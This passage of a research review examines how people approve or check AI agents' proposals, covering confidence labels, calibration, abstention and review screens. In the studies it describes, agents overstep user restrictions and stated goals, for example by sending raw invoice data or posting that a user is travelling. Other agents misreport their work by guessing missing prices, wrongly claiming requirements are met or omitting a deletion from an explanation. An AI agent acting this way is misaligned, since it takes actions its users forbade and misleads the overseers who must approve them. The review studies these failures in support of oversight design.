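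Mistakes were also easier to recognise in the laboratory. In Gegoff and colleagues' 2023 experiment, the researchers told participants in advance about the two kinds of error the Recommender could make, and the map contained the figures needed to find them. The "projected outcome" in the experiment was an intermediate sum, such as the minutes a storm would add. An approver has no correct answer against which to check the forecast that checkout errors will fall below 1%. A dry run comes closer to the laboratory display, but it covers only the action's direct effects.

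Participants in the vehicle experiments learned after every mission whether the Recommender had been right, so they had up to 150 chances in a few hours to learn when to trust it. They seem to have needed some of that practice before the fuller display helped them. In the second 2025 experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues, people who started with the full display did no better than people who started with the sparse one. Among those who saw these displays in the last block of 50 missions, the full display led to more hits and a higher d′. An engineer who is on call one week in six may get much less practice, seeing only a handful of proposals each time.

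Few of the participants did the jobs that the experiments simulated. In van de Merwe and colleagues' review, 12 of the 17 experiments used non-experts, mostly students or local residents. Only four used people with relevant experience, and in two of those the experts were ordinary car drivers. Some later work has recruited professionals. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, by van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, 34 ship's navigators interpreted information from an autonomous collision-avoidance system, which is close to the first half of an approver's job.

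The few results from professionals do not suggest that expertise solves the problem. In one experiment in the review, airline pilots verified proposed flight diversions less when the display was more transparent. Skraaning and Jamieson tested licensed operators in a simulated nuclear control room and found that the placement of the information mattered. Operators responded faster and noticed more problems when the display showed the automation's activity beside the equipment it controlled. In a later experiment, separate screens described what an automated agent running the whole plant was doing, and operators noticed fewer problems in the plant. van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the extra screens drew attention away from the process. Putting the agent's reasoning in a separate tab from the service's graphs on an incident page could have the same effect on an engineer.

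## Experiments with stated confidence

A confidence figure is the easiest thing to add to a remediation proposal, and an engineer can read it in a second. But it contains nothing the engineer can check, so it helps only if right proposals get higher figures than wrong ones, by enough to change a sensible approver's decision.

### Accurate labels that did not help

In 2024, Tatasciore and colleagues tested stated confidence under more favorable conditions than an on-call engineer is likely to have. They gave 131 students 200 missions each of the vehicle task, with a Recommender that was right 75% of the time. Every student used the sparse display for 100 missions and the full display of the Recommender's calculations for the other 100. For 67 of the students, each recommendation also came with the words "somewhat confident" or "highly confident".

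The researchers told these students that "somewhat confident" recommendations were right 60% of the time and "highly confident" ones 90%, and made sure that this was true. In every 100 missions, 50 recommendations were "highly confident", of which 45 were right, and 50 were "somewhat confident", of which 30 were right. "Highly confident" therefore appeared on 60% of right recommendations and 20% of wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of 3. Feedback after each mission also let the students see that the labels were accurate.

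Sensitivity (d′) was 1.98 with the labels and 1.99 without them.

| | Hit rate | Correct rejection rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No labels, sparse display | 85% | 72% | 1.79 | −0.23 |
| No labels, full display | 91% | 73% | 2.18 | −0.40 |
| Labels, sparse display | 87% | 72% | 1.83 | −0.27 |
| Labels, full display | 91% | 73% | 2.13 | −0.39 |
| Labels, "somewhat confident" missions only | 87% | 74% | 1.87 | −0.23 |
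| Labels, "highly confident" missions only | 91% | 64% | 1.80 | −0.53 |

The last two rows show that the students did pay attention to the labels. When the Recommender was "highly confident", they accepted more right plans and more wrong ones, and made correct decisions in 10.3 seconds instead of 12.0. Each label appeared on half of the missions, so the two shifts roughly cancelled out. Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that the balance might change if one label were rare. An agent that calls nearly all its proposals "highly confident" could make its approvers more lenient overall.

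The researchers found no sign that a "somewhat confident" label prompted students to study the calculations on the full display and find the mistake, which was the effect they had hoped for. The full display raised hits and d′ by similar amounts whichever label appeared, and it hardly affected how often students rejected wrong plans.

### What a calibrated label is worth

One reason is that the labels were of little use in this task. Choosing the worse vehicle was equally bad whichever plan it belonged to, so advice was worth accepting if it was more than 50% likely to be right. Both 60% and 90% are above that, so a student who had no time to look at the map should have accepted every recommendation, with or without labels.

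A student who did look at the map could still benefit from the stated confidence by requiring clearer signs of a mistake before rejecting a "highly confident" plan. Under the equal-width model, with a d′ of 1.98, the best cut-off is a c of about −0.2 for "somewhat confident" plans and −1.1 for "highly confident" ones. Someone who used these two cut-offs perfectly would make only about 1.5 fewer mistakes per 100 missions than with the best single cut-off. The students moved their cut-off in the right direction, but by only about a third of the ideal amount.

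The labels become more useful when wrong approvals do more harm. If accepting a wrong plan does four times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the approval threshold is 80%, which lies between the two labels. The table below gives the lowest total harm an approver could achieve per 100 proposals, counting a wrong rejection as one unit.

| | Without labels | With labels |
|---|---|---|
| Equal harm, approver cannot check | 25 | 25 |
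| Equal harm, approver checks as well as the students | 13 | 11 |
| Wrong approval four times as harmful, approver cannot check | 75 | 50 |
| Wrong approval four times as harmful, approver checks as well as the students | 28 | 24 |

In the third row, the best policy without labels is to reject everything, which loses 75 right proposals. With labels, the approver can accept the "highly confident" half, which lets through 5 wrong proposals (20 units of harm), and reject the rest, which loses 30 right ones. This cuts the total harm by a third. The reduction is much smaller for an approver who can check proposals, because checking already catches most of the mistakes that the labels would help avoid.

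This is consistent with a difference between two earlier studies. According to Tatasciore and colleagues, Wiczorek and Manzey found that people doing a second task at the same time responded better to alarms with graded levels, such as "potentially too high", than to on/off alarms. Bartlett and McCarley found no benefit from graded certainty when people only judged whether an image contained more blue or more orange dots. Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that people with less time to verify advice may depend more on its stated confidence. On-call engineers often have little time to verify advice.

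The 85% in the checkout proposal would rarely change the decision, even if it were accurate. If 80% of the agent's proposals are right, a figure of 85% has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.4. An engineer who could not check the proposal should decide differently because of it only if a wrong fix did between 4 and 5.7 times as much harm as a wrong rejection. The engineer should approve below that range and reject above it, with or without the figure.

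### Pilots who rejected doubtful advice

Professionals have benefited from confidence information when low confidence meant that the advice was probably wrong. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006), 30 instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with a decision aid that helped them detect and respond to ice on the aircraft. Half of the pilots knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the other half saw its confidence change as they flew.

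The pilots shown updated confidence had significantly fewer icing-related stalls and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work. This willingness to change course would be valuable after a doubtful restart, since an engineer who expects the restart to fail may be quicker to try something else.

Tatasciore and colleagues point out that the aid was right 89% of the time when its confidence was high and 25% of the time when it was low. Some pilots said they rejected all low-confidence advice. If wrongly accepting advice and wrongly rejecting it were equally bad, this was a good rule because it was right three times in four, though it also meant rejecting the quarter of low-confidence advice that was correct.

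The same rule would have hurt the students, whose "somewhat confident" recommendations were right 60% of the time. For an approver with no other information, rejecting every proposal that has a 60% chance of being right makes sense only if applying a wrong fix does more than 1.5 times as much harm as rejecting a correct one. That is probably true of many repairs to a live service, but an approver has to know how often "low" confidence proposals are right before adopting the rule.

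### Withholding the doubtful proposals

An agent can apply such a rule itself by abstaining, which means it investigates the outage but proposes nothing when its confidence falls below a set level. With the students' labels and a threshold of 80%, it would withhold the half of its proposals labeled "somewhat confident", which contains 20 of the 25 wrong proposals and 30 of the 75 right ones.

For an approver who cannot check, this has the same result as showing the labels and having the approver follow them. If the approver can check, however, the lowest achievable harm at a cost ratio of four rises from about 24 units to 39, because nobody examines the 30 correct proposals that the agent withheld. The agent could offset some of that increase by still showing the evidence it found, which would give the engineer a head start on the diagnosis.

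Abstaining may also change how people treat the proposals they do receive. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, gave 455 people eight personal finance decisions. Participants chose an option, saw an AI's advice and could then change their answer. The AI gave one group no advice on two of the middle questions and advised the other group on all eight. The researchers compared how often people switched to the AI's recommendation on the last two questions, where everyone got advice.

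Among the 115 people who rated their financial skills highest, acceptance of the AI's advice was 53.3% if the AI had sometimes abstained and 38.2% if it had not. Among the others it was 68.1% and 73.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. Abstention seems to have prevented a decline in acceptance among the people who considered themselves skilled, whose acceptance did not rise over time. On questions they had initially got wrong, it fell from 56.7% to 41.4% when the AI always advised, but stayed above 60% when it sometimes abstained.

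Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the difference to the effort of repeatedly comparing one's own judgement with the AI's. The self-rated experts reported less mental effort when the AI abstained (2.1 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.6), but in the researchers' analysis this accounts for only about two percentage points of extra acceptance, leaving most of the 15-point gap unexplained.

The experiment cannot show whether abstention improves judgement about wrong advice, because the AI never gave any. It also abstained at random, whereas a useful agent would abstain when it was likely to be wrong. If on-call engineers reacted like the self-rated experts, they would approve more of the proposals the agent did make. That would be welcome if nearly all of those were right, but engineers would also be more likely to approve the few wrong ones.

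### How well confidence matches accuracy

The benefits calculated above assume that answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. Researchers call a forecaster calibrated when its stated confidence matches its accuracy in this way, and they usually measure miscalibration with the expected calibration error. They sort answers into bands by stated confidence, then find the gap in each band between the average confidence and the share of answers that were right. The error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each band. The students' labels had an expected calibration error of zero.

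*PACE-LM* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to attach a reliable confidence percentage to outage diagnoses. GPT-4, given records of similar past incidents, named the right root cause 43.4% of the time. The researchers then had GPT-4 score whether the past incidents held enough information to judge the diagnosis, and how well the diagnosis fitted them. They used 2,000 further incidents to learn how to convert the two scores into a percentage. The calibration error was 8.2 percentage points, compared with 26.1 when they used GPT-4's score for the diagnosis directly. *LM-PACE* (2024), the conference version, identifies the incidents as Microsoft's.

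Human reviewers judged that 86% of the diagnoses with a confidence of at least 80% closely matched the true cause. This is impressive, given that most of the system's diagnoses were wrong. However, in most of the evaluation, GPT-4 itself judged which diagnoses were correct. The assessor also did worse when past incidents provided little useful information, overrating wrong diagnoses and underrating right ones. Its confidence figures would therefore be least reliable for unfamiliar outages, when engineers would most want help.

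Diagnosis has improved greatly since then. *KRCA* (2026) describes an agent at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, that correctly identified both the faulty service and the type of failure in 82% of 483 emergency incidents. If the agent stated 82% confidence in every diagnosis, its calibration error over those incidents would be zero, but the figure would not help anyone decide which diagnoses to doubt.

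*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) proves a more general version of this point. A small calibration error does not show that the stated confidence is safe to act on, even though a large one shows that something is wrong. The paper recommends the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). This score also penalises confidence figures that fail to separate good answers from bad.

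Another measure covers only that separation. It is how often a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one, with ties counting as half. The students' labels score 0.70, where guessing would give 0.5. In *Finding Errors Is Not Enough* (2026), language models that judged the sentiment of texts had calibration errors of only about 3 to 10 points, but their separation scores ranged from 0.66 to 0.82. According to the same paper, picking out likely errors improves decisions only if the reviewer can correct them.

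Averages can hide large errors in particular kinds of case. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) inferred several models' estimates of their own accuracy from how often they passed a decision to a human. GPT-5-mini's average estimate was 80%, close to its true accuracy of 78%. But its estimate was 38 points too low on one set of loan decisions and 27 points too high on one set of judgements about toxic comments. An operations agent could likewise look well calibrated over a year but be badly overconfident about database connections.

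### Confidence after a long investigation

The tools an operations agent uses over the many steps to a diagnosis may affect its confidence. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested a small language model with and without tools. On general-knowledge questions that the model got wrong, its average confidence was 88% without tools and 95% after it was trained to use a search engine. On competition mathematics problems that it got wrong, its confidence fell from 97% without tools to 87% after it learned to run code. Xuan and colleagues think that search results give a model plausible material for a wrong answer, while running code can show it that something has failed.

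If the pattern holds for larger models, an agent that has read thousands of log lines may be more confident in a wrong diagnosis than one that has read none. A test that could contradict the diagnosis, such as comparing the proxy's count of busy connections with the database's, might lower its confidence. Even with code, the small model was still 87% confident in wrong answers. The researchers later reduced the calibration error of search agents by up to 68% by rewarding them for accurate confidence during training.

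*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) followed four models through tasks of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the current step number. The agents also became overconfident late in their runs, but averaging over all steps hid this. A remediation proposal comes at the end of a run, so a company should check end-of-run confidence figures separately.

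*Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026) tested an agent called Decision2Care on 546 hospital admissions, with a rule that sent any diagnosis below 70% confidence to a clinician. The agent got 71 diagnoses wrong, and the rule sent 67 of those to a clinician. Of the diagnoses that were not sent, 98.5% were correct. These figures imply that confidence of 70% or more was about ten times as common among correct diagnoses as among wrong ones, which makes the agent's confidence a much stronger signal than the students' labels.

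The rule achieved this by sending roughly half of all admissions to a clinician, though the agent's diagnosis was right in about three-quarters of those cases. A hospital may accept that workload more readily than an on-call team would at night. Each of the four errors the rule missed arose from a single imaging report, which raised the agent's confidence from 23–47% to 72–85%. When the researchers removed the report, the agent reached the correct diagnosis in three of the four cases. A graph of 500 busy connections could similarly mislead an operations agent and make it more confident in a wrong diagnosis.

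A company could test its own agent by counting how many proposals at each confidence level turned out to be right, but this takes many incidents. If 45 of 50 proposals marked "90%" were right, the true rate could plausibly be from about 80% to 97%. That range is too wide to tell whether such proposals meet a threshold of 91%.

### Words and percentages

Many products use a word such as "high" instead of a percentage. Tatasciore and colleagues chose words because numbers can take more effort to interpret, and they cite an experiment by Bisantz and colleagues in which people judged about equally well with words or numbers. But readers may not know where one category ends and the next begins, so the researchers told the students what each label meant. Bartlett and McCarley compared numerical formats in their dot task, and neither percentages nor odds such as "39 to 1" improved people's use of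 the advice.

Without a definition, the same confidence label can mean different things. *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* (2026) compared two systems that suggest psychiatric diagnoses. The first used "high" for only five reports and was right in all of them. The second used it for 46 and was right in 31, or 67%. The first system was right in 68% of the reports it marked "moderate", so its "moderate" was about as accurate as the second system's "high". An engineer who changed companies, or whose company switched to a new model, could easily misread the label.

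In *ARGUS*, Senja, Razavi Zadegan and Leitner (2026) built an agent that diagnoses faults in Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines. A prototype displayed the language model's own confidence, but the researchers found that this was uncalibrated and varied when they repeated the same incident. They replaced it with a label set by fixed rules, based on the share of the agent's data requests that succeeded and whether it also found a relevant troubleshooting guide, past incident or background document. On-call engineers have disagreed about what such a label is for.

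The new label was consistent, but it measured how complete the evidence was, not whether the diagnosis was correct. In the researchers' ten test incidents, their rules give "Very High" to seven reports and "High" to the three where some data requests had failed. All three "High" reports had a fully correct diagnosis and usable fixes. Of the seven "Very High" reports, two had only partly correct diagnoses, and three recommended fixes that were vague, incomplete or wrong. Ten incidents are far too few to conclude that reports with the higher label are worse, but they give no reason to trust a fix more because its report has the higher label.

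Senja and colleagues also interviewed six on-call engineers. Two found the label useful, while three ignored it under stress or thought it harmful. One worried that showing high confidence too early would "guide the team into the wrong direction". Several proposed that missing evidence should lower the label, but that nothing should raise it above what the evidence supports. This rule would make approvers more cautious when the agent could not see part of the system, but it would not have flagged any of the three bad fixes in the tests, because the agent had retrieved all the data it asked for.

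## Experiments on approving and checking AI agents' work

In most experiments so far, an AI answered a question or recommended one of a few options. In a few recent studies, participants judged what an AI agent was about to do or had just done on a computer, which is closer to the approver's job. These agents handled email, files, purchases and web searches, not live services.

### A permitted action that breaks a rule

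Suppose a company asks an agent to reconcile its suppliers' invoices and send only summary totals to the outside auditor. Several steps later, the agent asks permission to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The agent is allowed to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name looks ordinary. But the agent built the file from the raw invoice rows, so sending it would break the instruction, and nobody could tell that from the request alone.

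*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested what reviewers need to see in such cases. Eighty unpaid volunteers recruited through social media each made 12 decisions, for 960 in total. Half of the proposed actions, six per participant, broke a restriction that the user had stated. Two of the six violations were evident from the action itself, such as a transfer to a prohibited recipient. The other four, like the invoice file, were visible only in light of the agent's earlier steps.

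Each participant used one of four screens, with 20 people per screen:

- **Short description:** a brief account of the action, as in an ordinary approval prompt.
- **Exact arguments:** the details of the call as well, such as which file would go to whom.
- **Full log:** the exact arguments, the user's original restriction, and everything the agent had done, in time order.
- **Statement of consequence:** the same facts as the full log, organised around what the action would bring about.

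The last screen began with the restriction in the user's own words. Below it, the agent's history appeared beside the exact action awaiting approval. The statement of consequence appeared directly above the buttons. In the invoice example, it began "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows" and added that the proposed action would send the attachment to the auditor. The statement did not mention that this broke the restriction, so participants had to compare the two themselves. They could open the log entries that supported the statement.

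Hossain and colleagues published the approval rates and times below. The d′ and c values are calculated from those rates, pooled across the 20 people who used each screen.

| Screen | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | d′ | c | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 1.26 | −0.75 | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 1.45 | −0.56 | 23.4 s |
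| Full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 1.60 | −0.35 | 38.6 s |
| Statement of consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 1.77 | −0.19 | 33.2 s |

Participants with more information were better at telling unsafe actions from legitimate ones, and they were also more cautious. Caution alone could have produced much of the fall in unsafe approvals. If their ability to tell the two apart (d′) had stayed at 1.26 while their threshold for approval rose as much as it did, they would have approved about 33% of unsafe actions, but only 79% of legitimate ones. Better discrimination accounts for the difference between these rates and the observed ones.

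The change would be worthwhile for most operations teams. Suppose that 80 proposals in 100 are right, that a wrong rejection does one unit of harm and a wrong approval ten, and that approvers behave like these participants. Total harm would then be about 117 units with the short description, 95 with the exact arguments, 75 with the full log and 60 with the statement of consequence. Rejecting every proposal would cause 80 units, less than approvers would cause with the short description or the exact arguments.

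The extra 17 seconds would matter little in most outages. The added effort might matter more over a long shift, since average scores on a standard workload questionnaire rose from 27 to 43 out of 100. Approvers may also become less careful when bad proposals are rare. Hossain and colleagues expect this habituation to be the main risk then, but they could not test for it because half the actions in their experiment were unsafe.

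### Which part of the screen helped

The full log added both the restriction and the agent's history to the exact arguments, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. Restating the restriction might account for a good share of the improvement. It takes one line, and without it a reviewer has to remember or guess the rule. An operations team may have its own rules, such as a ban on interrupting payments during a sale, which an engineer who has just woken up could easily forget.

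Only the last step held the facts constant. Participants approved 39 of 120 unsafe actions with the full log and 29 of 120 with the statement of consequence. Adjusting for differences between participants and scenarios gave an estimated reduction of 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. The researchers had not preregistered the analysis, that is, publicly committed to it before collecting the data. This experiment therefore does not establish that the statement helps, although it may well do so.

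The statement was designed to reveal violations that depended on earlier steps, and unsafe approvals of these fell from 29 to 22 of 80. But unsafe approvals fell by a similar proportion, from 10 to 7 of 40, for violations evident from the action itself, so the group with the statement may simply have been more cautious. Where a violation depended on a chain of several steps, participants approved 7 of 30 in each group. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may be too short to convey such a chain.

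The evidence that the statement sped up decisions is slightly stronger. Decisions took about five seconds less with the statement than with the log, and the interval just excluded zero. Participants also answered more questions about the situation correctly with the statement (81.7%) than with the log (76.7%), although that difference could be due to chance.

Every statement in the experiment was true. In practice, software would have to work out what each file contained and where it came from, and an approver might accept a confident but mistaken statement without opening the log. Hossain and colleagues say the next study should include statements that are deliberately wrong or incomplete.

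The monitoring software was tested separately. It records the agent's actual calls, not the agent's description of them, and tracks which files derive from which. For each proposed action, it reports a violation, no violation, or too little evidence to decide. On 240 prepared cases, it cleared 113 of the 120 legitimate actions and 7 of the 120 violations. That corresponds to a d′ of about 3.1, compared with 1.77 for people using the best screen. The comparison is rough because people judged different cases, and many cases were variants of the same few scenarios.

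If software can compute a consequence and compare it with a written rule this reliably, it can block most violations before a person sees them. When the researchers let the monitor block actions, one agent carried out a forbidden action in 6 of 120 runs instead of 52. The agent also completed slightly fewer legitimate tasks, 100 instead of 104. Hossain and colleagues propose sending people the cases in which the monitor lacks evidence, with a statement of what is missing. A real company could have many such cases, since the monitor did much worse when it received only part of the agent's record.

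### Plain descriptions and fewer prompts

A larger experiment also found that describing an action clearly is not enough to make people reject it when they should. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) analysed data from 113 Americans who worked outside the software industry and supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Eleven of the assistant's 18 actions were necessary for the day's stated goals. The other seven went beyond those goals, such as reading bank transactions or posting publicly that the user was travelling. Every request described the action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved.

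The 34 people who had to decide on every action approved 94.1% of the necessary ones and 40.3% of the others. These rates give a d′ of about 1.8 and a c of about −0.66. The participants told necessary actions from the others about as well as those shown the statement of consequence in Hossain and colleagues' study, but were much more inclined to approve.

Some of these approvals may have been reasonable. Thirty of the 34 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but few travellers would mind. Excluding that action, the approval rate for unrequested actions falls to 32%. A remediation proposal is easier to score because whether a restart is the right repair does not depend on the approver's preferences.

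For another 44 people, a language model reviewed the actions first. It automatically approved eight necessary actions and referred the other ten to the participant, including all seven that went beyond the goals and should have been rejected. Participants still approved 46.1% of these unrequested actions, so seeing fewer and more doubtful requests did not make them noticeably more suspicious. Engineers could respond the same way when a control layer such as Google's refers only the riskier repairs to them. Telling them why it referred a proposal might help, but Yan did not test that.

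The remaining 35 people set standing rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the assistant then asked about an action that went beyond the goals, they approved it 66.8% of the time. Yan recruited part of this group after random assignment had ended, so the comparison with the other groups is less reliable. Still, setting rules beforehand did not seem to make people stricter when a request arrived.

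### Errors in a reasonable process

A reviewer can also check an agent's work after it finishes and decide whether to accept the result. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied this in three stages, using Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system whose agent carries out tasks in a web browser. Each stage had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

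In the first stage, participants gave the agent tasks and supervised it through the existing interface, which listed every action alongside summaries and screenshots. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes instead of daily tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent had failed to find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them worked out the correct answer. Many found the list of actions too long and repetitive to follow.

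The second stage tested three shorter displays on tasks the agent had already finished. A flowchart showed the agent's main steps as connected boxes. A cited summary justified the answer in a short text with links to screenshots. A specification listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants recognized wrong answers as wrong 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the cited summary and 65% with the specification. Each display came with different tasks, so differences in how hard the errors were to find may explain some of the gap. Participants took the longest with the specification.

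Participants who accepted a wrong answer most often explained that the agent's process seemed reasonable. One believed the result because "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". But an agent can follow a sensible plan and still get a step wrong. For the aquarium passes, the plan is to find the two sets of prices, multiply by the number of visits and subtract. A flowchart of those steps would look the same whether the agent had found the youth price or guessed it. If wrong answers usually come from reasonable plans too, a reasonable plan is only weak evidence that the answer is right (its likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is close to 1).

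The presence of evidence misled some people in a similar way. One participant accepted a wrong answer after seeing the kind of information they themselves would have relied on. Others skipped some of the screenshots for a claim, or wrongly believed they had checked everything.

### Ticks and false confidence

In the third stage, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the better features into a new interface and compared it with the original list of actions. The new interface marked each requirement in a checklist with a green tick if met, a yellow question mark if unknown, or a red cross if contradicted. It also listed the agent's assumptions and linked every item to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with either interface, and half of the answers were wrong. Participants could search the web themselves and had about five minutes per answer.

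The counts in the first two rows below follow from the published averages. Confidence is on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | Original interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Overall accuracy | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |
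| Average time to reject a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |

Accuracy rose only because participants accepted two more right answers. They missed as many errors as with the original interface, and were more confident when they missed them. Participants using the original interface were noticeably less sure about the wrong answers they accepted than about the right ones, but this difference disappeared with the new interface.

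Losing that difference could do harm during an outage. An engineer who has some doubt about a restart may ask a colleague before approving it or watch the graphs closely afterwards, while one who feels sure has less reason to do either.

These figures come from very few people. The averages for accepted wrong answers are based on 11 judgements with each interface, and the interval for the rise in confidence barely excludes zero. The time saved when participants caught an error could be due to chance.

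Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks contributed to the false confidence, though they did not test the ticks separately. The researchers filled in the checklist by hand from the agent's own account of its work, so a requirement got a tick even if the agent had wrongly reported meeting it. Participants could easily mistake a tick for an independent check. One complained that the display showed no uncertainty and seemed "100% confident".

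Participants also tended to check what was easy to check, such as arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed errors elsewhere. Several wondered whether the agent had overlooked better sources. One said they could "only check like certain facts if they're right or wrong", not whether the search had been complete.

Showing the agent's assumptions was more promising. In the second stage, two participants used them to find errors, and others liked seeing which choices the agent had made without asking. Participants also wanted the display to distinguish information that contradicted a requirement from information the agent had failed to find. Listing assumptions draws attention to gaps in the work, but a few people found an empty or very short list suspicious, and the list would be misleading if the agent did not recognise what it had assumed.

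### Why a better summary had different effects

Both studies compared a long record with a more organised version of it. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, the organised version may have reduced unsafe approvals, and participants' confidence matched their accuracy slightly better. Their Brier score, where lower is better, fell from 0.164 to 0.143. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' final test, the organised version did not help people catch more errors, and it made them more confident about the ones they missed.

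One likely reason is that the summaries came from different sources. The statements of consequence were all true, and the design bases them on a record of what the agent did. The ticks repeated what the agent had reported, including its mistakes. If Hossain and colleagues had included false statements, their results might have been closer to those for the ticks.

The judgements were also different. A restriction is written down, and a complete record of the agent's actions is usually enough to decide whether the next action would break it. The reviewer of the invoice file needs only the rule, the file's contents and its destination, which can all fit on one screen.

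The cause of an outage is not written down anywhere, and an accurate record of the investigation can still support a wrong diagnosis. An approver who suspects a wrong diagnosis has to ask what the agent did not look at. Judging an answer about aquarium tickets is closer to this kind of review, because the missing price might have been on a page the agent never opened.

Suppose the team in the checkout outage has a rule that nobody may interrupt payments without consulting the payments team. A screen could show that rule above a statement that the proposed restart would cut off about 300 payments in progress. An engineer who read both would probably call the payments team before approving the restart. But the statement, like any account of the blast radius, would not reveal a wrong diagnosis.

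A checklist could make the wrong diagnosis look more convincing. The agent could accurately tick off a full connection pool and timeouts in the log, which fit either cause. The checklist would be more useful if it marked the longest-running query as unchecked, or listed as an assumption that the 13:55 release was unrelated. These lines would point to the slow query, but nobody has tested whether they would change an engineer's decision.

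For remediation proposals in general, the gain would therefore probably be smaller than the rise in d′ from 1.26 to 1.77. A similar gain is more plausible for proposals that break a known rule, such as a ban on changes during a sale, than for those based on the agent's misunderstanding of the fault.

### What on-call engineers have been asked to judge

No published experiment appears to have given on-call engineers a mix of correct and incorrect remediation proposals and counted how many of each they approved. The closest studies measured other outcomes.

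In *Nissist* (2024), 20 on-call engineers each handled five incidents, some by hand and some with an assistant that used a language model and troubleshooting guides. For simple incidents, the assistant cut mitigation time by almost 99%. The experiment did not measure whether engineers would have rejected a wrong step. Zhao and colleagues describe it as unusual among studies of operations agents because it involved users.

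In *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation*, D'Antonio and Xie (2025) followed eight engineers at Amazon Web Services for 17 weeks while an agent commented on 232 incident tickets. They measured how long tickets stayed open and how often engineers updated their troubleshooting guides. In the first eight weeks, the average time that tickets from automatic alerts stayed open varied from less than a day to almost 13 days from week to week, so it would be hard to attribute any improvement to the agent. They did not record whether the engineers accepted the agent's suggestions or whether those suggestions were right.

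Security analysts do similar work when they investigate alerts and decide what to do. Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, built an agent for a university's security team and examined 108 alerts that six experienced analysts handled with it. The agent gathered evidence, drafted a report and recommended an action, but could not change any system. The analysts used at least part of its text in their reports on 98 alerts, but kept its recommendation for only 74. For the other 34 of the 108 alerts, they removed the proposed action and recorded that none was needed.

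The analysts were therefore willing to use the agent's findings without following its advice. They sometimes knew things the agent could not look up. The agent labelled 40 alerts uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of them as harmless. Fifteen of the 26 came from one pattern of network traffic, which looked odd in isolation but was ordinary at a university where students run their own devices. An on-call engineer may similarly know that one service always slows down during a nightly backup.

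The form of the evidence affected whether analysts used the agent. For more than four weeks, it reported its findings only as text, and analysts used it for only three of the alerts in the study. The researchers then added screenshots of the pages where it had found each result. Analysts used it for the other 105 alerts over roughly the next two months, although its analysis had not changed. The screenshots let analysts verify that the model had not invented a result. But no independent expert checked which recommendations were right, so the study cannot show whether the screenshots improved the analysts' judgement or only made them more comfortable with the agent.

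The six on-call engineers whom Senja and colleagues interviewed also treated the agent's diagnosis and its advice differently. All six used the diagnosis to form their first hypothesis but questioned the recommended fixes. One said, "If it did not include recommended fixes, I would fully trust it". This caution would be valuable in real approvals, but it may not carry over to them, because the engineers expressed it in an interview, where they could read the reports at leisure and had no failing service to restore.

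One case in the same study suggests that practical experience matters when judging a fix. Two raters scored the agent's recommendations in ten test incidents. Both gave full marks to a recommendation that included a command to look for a missing software image in Amazon's image registry. The image came from a different registry, so the command could not have found it. A practising on-call engineer, whom the researchers had brought in to settle disagreements, noticed the problem and marked the recommendation down.

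## How accurate the displayed information is

In many experiments so far, researchers made sure that the supporting facts on the screen were correct. A company that adds predicted effects or a blast radius to a remediation proposal has to produce those facts itself, within minutes of an alert. Some come from a tool that processes the exact command, some from a map of the system that may be out of date, and some from the agent's own account of its work.

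### What a dry run computes

Terraform is a widely used tool for managing cloud infrastructure. Engineers write files that describe the servers, databases and networks they want, and Terraform makes whatever changes are needed to match. Its plan command is a dry run. HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*, part of the official documentation, describes three steps:

1. Terraform reads the current settings of the objects it already manages and updates its own record of them, called the state.
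2. It compares the engineers' files with that record and notes every difference.
3. It lists the actions that would remove the differences, such as creating, changing, replacing or deleting an object.

Suppose an agent edits a file to raise a database's connection limit from 500 to 800, and accidentally removes the lines that describe a backup server. The plan would list the new limit as a change and the backup server as a deletion. The agent's explanation would probably mention only the limit.

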